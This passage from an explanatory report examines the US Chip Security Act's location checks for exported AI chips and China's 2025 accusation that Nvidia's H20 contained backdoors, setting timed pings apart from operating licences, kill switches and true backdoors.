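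How much business American chipmakers would lose depends on what else buyers can get. Nvidia evidently thinks it can impose monitoring on foreign cloud companies without losing too many of them, though it decided to do so while Congress was negotiating the bill. The loss is probably small as long as American chips are clearly the best available. It would grow if foreign chips caught up, which is why the amendment includes a waiver and a yearly assessment of foreign competition. The hoped-for gain, easier exports to trusted countries, is less certain, because Commerce only has to make any recommendations it has for easing them.

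Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the opposite complaint, that the bill has become too weak and too slow. The text calls for "periodic" audits, and a data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Advance notice is a serious concern because a Commerce officer was allegedly deceived in the Super Micro case. The bill's wording does not prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits, but a department under pressure from industry might not require them.

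The delay also gives smugglers more time. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 works out at nearly 640 a day. At that rate, almost 120,000 chips would reach China during the 185 days that the later texts add to the first deadline. The estimate is uncertain, and the checks would not have stopped all of those chips. As Rehman points out, the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

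### Where the bill stands

The House and Senate each write their own defence bill, and their leaders then negotiate a single text for both to pass. In mid-July 2026, reports emerged that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act concerns the machines that make advanced chips. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to putting "negative content about China" into the defence bill.

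The House passed its version of the 2027 NDAA, H.R. 8800, on 22 July (Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026)). Huizenga had offered his amendment to that bill, but it is unclear whether the House adopted it. Press reports instead connect the chip bills with the Senate's version and the final negotiations.

In the Senate, S. 1705 went to the Banking Committee in May 2025, so the support of the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was important. He first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last one needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which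 draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. As of 4 December, the leaders expected to release the final text within days.

The bill's chances now look good. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects President Trump to sign this one with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending it authorises. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. Both spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

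Congress recently dropped another chip bill at a late stage, though. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence package, and the final law left it out.

The wording is harder to predict than the vote. Faisal describes the measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators have kept a choice of methods and that not everyone would have to use pings. The description doesn't show whether the one-year deadline, the waiver or the clauses on kill switches and geofencing remain.

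## How China used the US proposals to allege backdoors in Nvidia chips

Location checks are one of several proposals, known as on-chip governance, to build functions into chips that would help enforce rules on who uses them, where and for what. Some of the other proposals would do much more than report a chip's location. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities and state media pointed to American proposals when they accused Nvidia of selling chips with backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device that bypass its owner's control.

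### What American researchers had proposed

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) set out two functions that go beyond location. CNAS calls one of them "verification", though it concerns what a chip does rather than where it is. It lets someone else check claims by the chip's user, such as how much computing went into training an AI model or which data the training used, without requiring the user to hand over sensitive data. The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor designed to produce reports that the user can't fake.

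The other function is an operating licence. A security module on the chip would stop the chip from working unless it had a current licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS intended this for chips acquired in breach of export rules and for users who refuse a legally required check. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, described a more ambitious use to Wired, in which a protocol could let developers deploy a model only if it had scored well enough on a safety test (Knight, 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*).

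A report from the RAND Corporation, another think tank, described a similar scheme, according to the blogger struct (2024). The blogger likened both schemes to digital rights management, the technical locks that publishers put on films and games.

CNAS wrote that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor "back doors". The claim about secrecy is fair, because owners would know about the licence. But anyone who can refuse to renew a licence can disable the chip remotely, so the licence would also be a kill switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents a similar idea. Each chip would contain thousands of security blocks that separately check for permission to run, so an attacker could not defeat the switch by breaking just one.

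In the summer of 2025, these functions were at different stages:

| Function | Status for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Reporting location | Prototype, demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 with rented Google cloud servers |
| Proving what a chip was used for | Proposal, relying partly on features already in chips |
| Requiring a renewable licence | Proposal, though some other commercial hardware works this way |
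| Disabling a chip remotely | Proposal |

CNAS wrote that AI chips had only some of the components of its design, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. These proposals are easy to mistake for existing products because CNAS also stressed that much of the necessary technology was already on sale, including in Nvidia's chips. Its examples included the iPhone's ability to block unauthorised apps and Google's remote checks on the chips in its own data centres.

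### The summons and Nvidia's replies

In July 2025, the US lifted its restriction on the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, and sales seemed about to recover. Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that the makers of some foreign chips and devices might have built backdoors into them, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese-made chips. The same month, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced AI chips.

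On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates CAC's notice. CAC said it acted because US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". CAC did not name the lawmakers or the experts, but Geopolitechs connects the notice with the Chip Security Act.

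Translations of the second ground differ. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a version in which the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking", a much stronger claim than that the technology is mature.

Under Chinese law a summons is not usually a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure in China had to stop using its products.

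Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening, saying that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, responded with a commentary headlined "How can we trust you, Nvidia?" and demanded convincing proof.

On 5 August Nvidia published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. It appeared in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber repeated the denial and argued against the American proposals. He wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers", and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone"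 feature, and did not discuss timed pings.

Five days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published an article claiming that Nvidia could shut chips down remotely through a hardware backdoor. The article drew on the CNAS report and, according to Tech Edition's *Nvidia’s H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025), also cited the May 2025 bill and a US surveillance effort from 1992. It concluded that the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

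### Why the proposals are not evidence of a backdoor

None of this shows that the H20 has a backdoor. Members of Congress wanted to require location checks because exported chips did not have to have them. A technology can also be mature without being installed. The H100 demonstration shows that someone who runs the right software on a chip can check its location, but it is not evidence of hidden software in the H20.

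A defender of the allegation could answer that a secret function would not appear in a public bill. That is true, but then the bill is no help to the accusers, and they need evidence from the chip itself. CAC's notice contains none. It asked Nvidia to provide the proof. Yuyuan Tantian offered no concrete evidence either, as All About Industries' *Why business with China is becoming more challenging* points out. (The same article wrongly describes the US bill as requiring backdoors, so the confusion was not only Chinese.)

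The backdoor allegation has no published technical support. Useful evidence would be an undocumented command in the H20's firmware, or a recording of a chip responding to a signal that its owner had not authorised. Chinese engineers had had time to look, because Nvidia had launched the H20 in 2024. Neither a failure to find a backdoor nor Nvidia's denial would prove that there is none.

Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company 360, thought that Nvidia probably did not intend to add backdoors but that the US government could pressure it to do so. He suggested that Nvidia invite independent inspectors to examine its chips.

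### Why foreign buyers might still be wary

Even if the H20 has no backdoor, Zhou's worry stands if US law might one day oblige Nvidia to add functions its customers don't want. The May 2025 bill gave buyers some reason to think this possible, because it ordered a study that covered ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets this as slowing chips down or adding a kill switch. The bill's drafters evidently saw a risk too, because they required the study to consider whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities.

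Later versions of the bill are more reassuring. The March 2026 version included a clause meant to keep required mechanisms from affecting how chips function, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which also supports the bill, quotes a clause against reading the bill as requiring anything "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group concludes that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause only means that the bill does not require them.

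Chip makers would probably add location checks through a software update, which is another reason for caution. Supporters see it as an advantage that a timed ping needs nothing more. But CNAS suggested using firmware updates to put early operating licences on exported chips, and researchers have separately proposed an off-switch that would use firmware and the chips' existing security hardware. Buyers who install Nvidia's firmware therefore have to trust that a later version will not do more, with or without the bill. News of the secret trackers in server shipments came out in the same month as Nvidia's post, which probably made that trust harder.

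CAIS Action Fund replies that a timed ping exposes no user data. This is true of the model and the data being processed, because the chip only signs a random number and sends neither to the server. But the exchange does reveal that a particular chip is switched on and roughly where it is. The group points out that chip operators already monitor power use and temperature, and that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model, which is arguably more sensitive.

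The group also stresses that companies would hold the results and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That limits routine surveillance, but it may not reassure a Chinese or Malaysian customer when the company is American and subject to American law. The June 2026 amendment weakens the reassurance further by widening the reporting duty, which could extend to failed checks.

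### The Clipper Chip comparison

Reber's post compares built-in controls with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could read them because it had access to the keys through an arrangement called key escrow. Researchers found serious flaws, users distrusted the device, and the government eventually abandoned it. Yuyuan Tantian's reference to 1992 may be to an earlier stage of the project.

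CAIS Action Fund argues that the comparison with Clipper fails for timed pings because they need no new hardware, they can't read anyone's data, and the process would be public and run by companies, whereas Clipper was a government programme with classified algorithms. The point about data is the most convincing, since Clipper existed so that the government could read private messages, and a ping doesn't give access to any. The point about hardware is weaker, since a bad software update can also create a security hole.

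The comparison with Clipper fits an operating licence better. Licences would make many chips depend on one renewal system, much as Clipper made many users' security depend on one central store of keys. An attacker who took control of the renewal system might be able to stop all the chips. Reber's objection is therefore strong against the more ambitious proposals but weak against a timed ping.

### Telling a location check from a backdoor

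Five questions help to distinguish the functions that people confused in the argument over the H20. The answers below assume that the chip maker builds a timed ping or an operating licence the way supporters of that feature describe it.

| Question | Timed ping | Operating licence | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner know about it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can trigger it? | A known landmark server | The manufacturer or regulator that renews the licence | Anyone who knows the way in |
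| What does it reveal? | Which chip is running, and roughly where | Depends on the licence terms | Possibly anything on the device |
| Can it change how the chip works? | No | Yes, it can stop the chip | Possibly |
| Can outsiders inspect it? | Yes, if the manufacturer gives them access | Yes, if the manufacturer gives them access | Only if they find it |

A manufacturer could still turn a location check into covert tracking by hiding it in an update, even if the check revealed only the chip's location. If the same software could also receive commands to slow the chip, it would contain a kill switch. Outside inspection lets buyers check for both problems without relying on Nvidia or the US government.

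In his post, Reber defended optional tools that the user controls, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds. It is still not a backdoor, because the customers know about it and install it themselves.

### What followed for Nvidia in China

By 12 August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent a range of firms notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for work related to government or national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Later that month the Chinese tech company Tencent said it had enough processors and no plans to buy H20s, according to a Chinese press report summarised in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). China had provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the company's previous financial year. DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境* reports that Beijing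 in effect blocked H20 sales from August on.

Officials who feared a backdoor would be expected to give stricter advice for government work, but Beijing also had other reasons to discourage purchases. It had been trying for years to make China less dependent on foreign technology, and US officials had said publicly that selling the H20 could curb the growth of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Nvidia had also agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese sales. In a note that later disappeared, the Chinese research firm ICwise said CAC's review served partly to remind companies not to rely too heavily on one chip. The investment firm Bernstein forecast that domestic chips could rise from 17 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2023 to 55 per cent by 2027.

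China's treatment of the H200 suggests that these other motives mattered a good deal. In January 2026, after Washington approved sales of this stronger chip, Chinese customs officials told agents that it could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. Reuters' sources, cited by DW, said the authorities gave no reason. Analysts suspected that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chip makers or gain leverage in trade talks. So China was willing to block Nvidia's chips without publicly alleging backdoors, and it might well have discouraged the H20 even if nobody in Washington had proposed tracking.

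The restrictions on the H200 may not have been complete or permanent. Nvidia announced in March 2026 that it was restarting production of the chip for China, and reports emerged in November that a Chinese university had bought several, according to the Global Times article *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

In July 2026, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang objected to the chip bills, complaining of damage to global supply chains and the "weaponising" of trade. The remarks Chow quotes do not mention backdoors. In November, the foreign ministry called the new US rule on remote access to AI chips "economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). That complaint was also about trade and the treatment of Chinese companies, not hidden functions in the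 chips.
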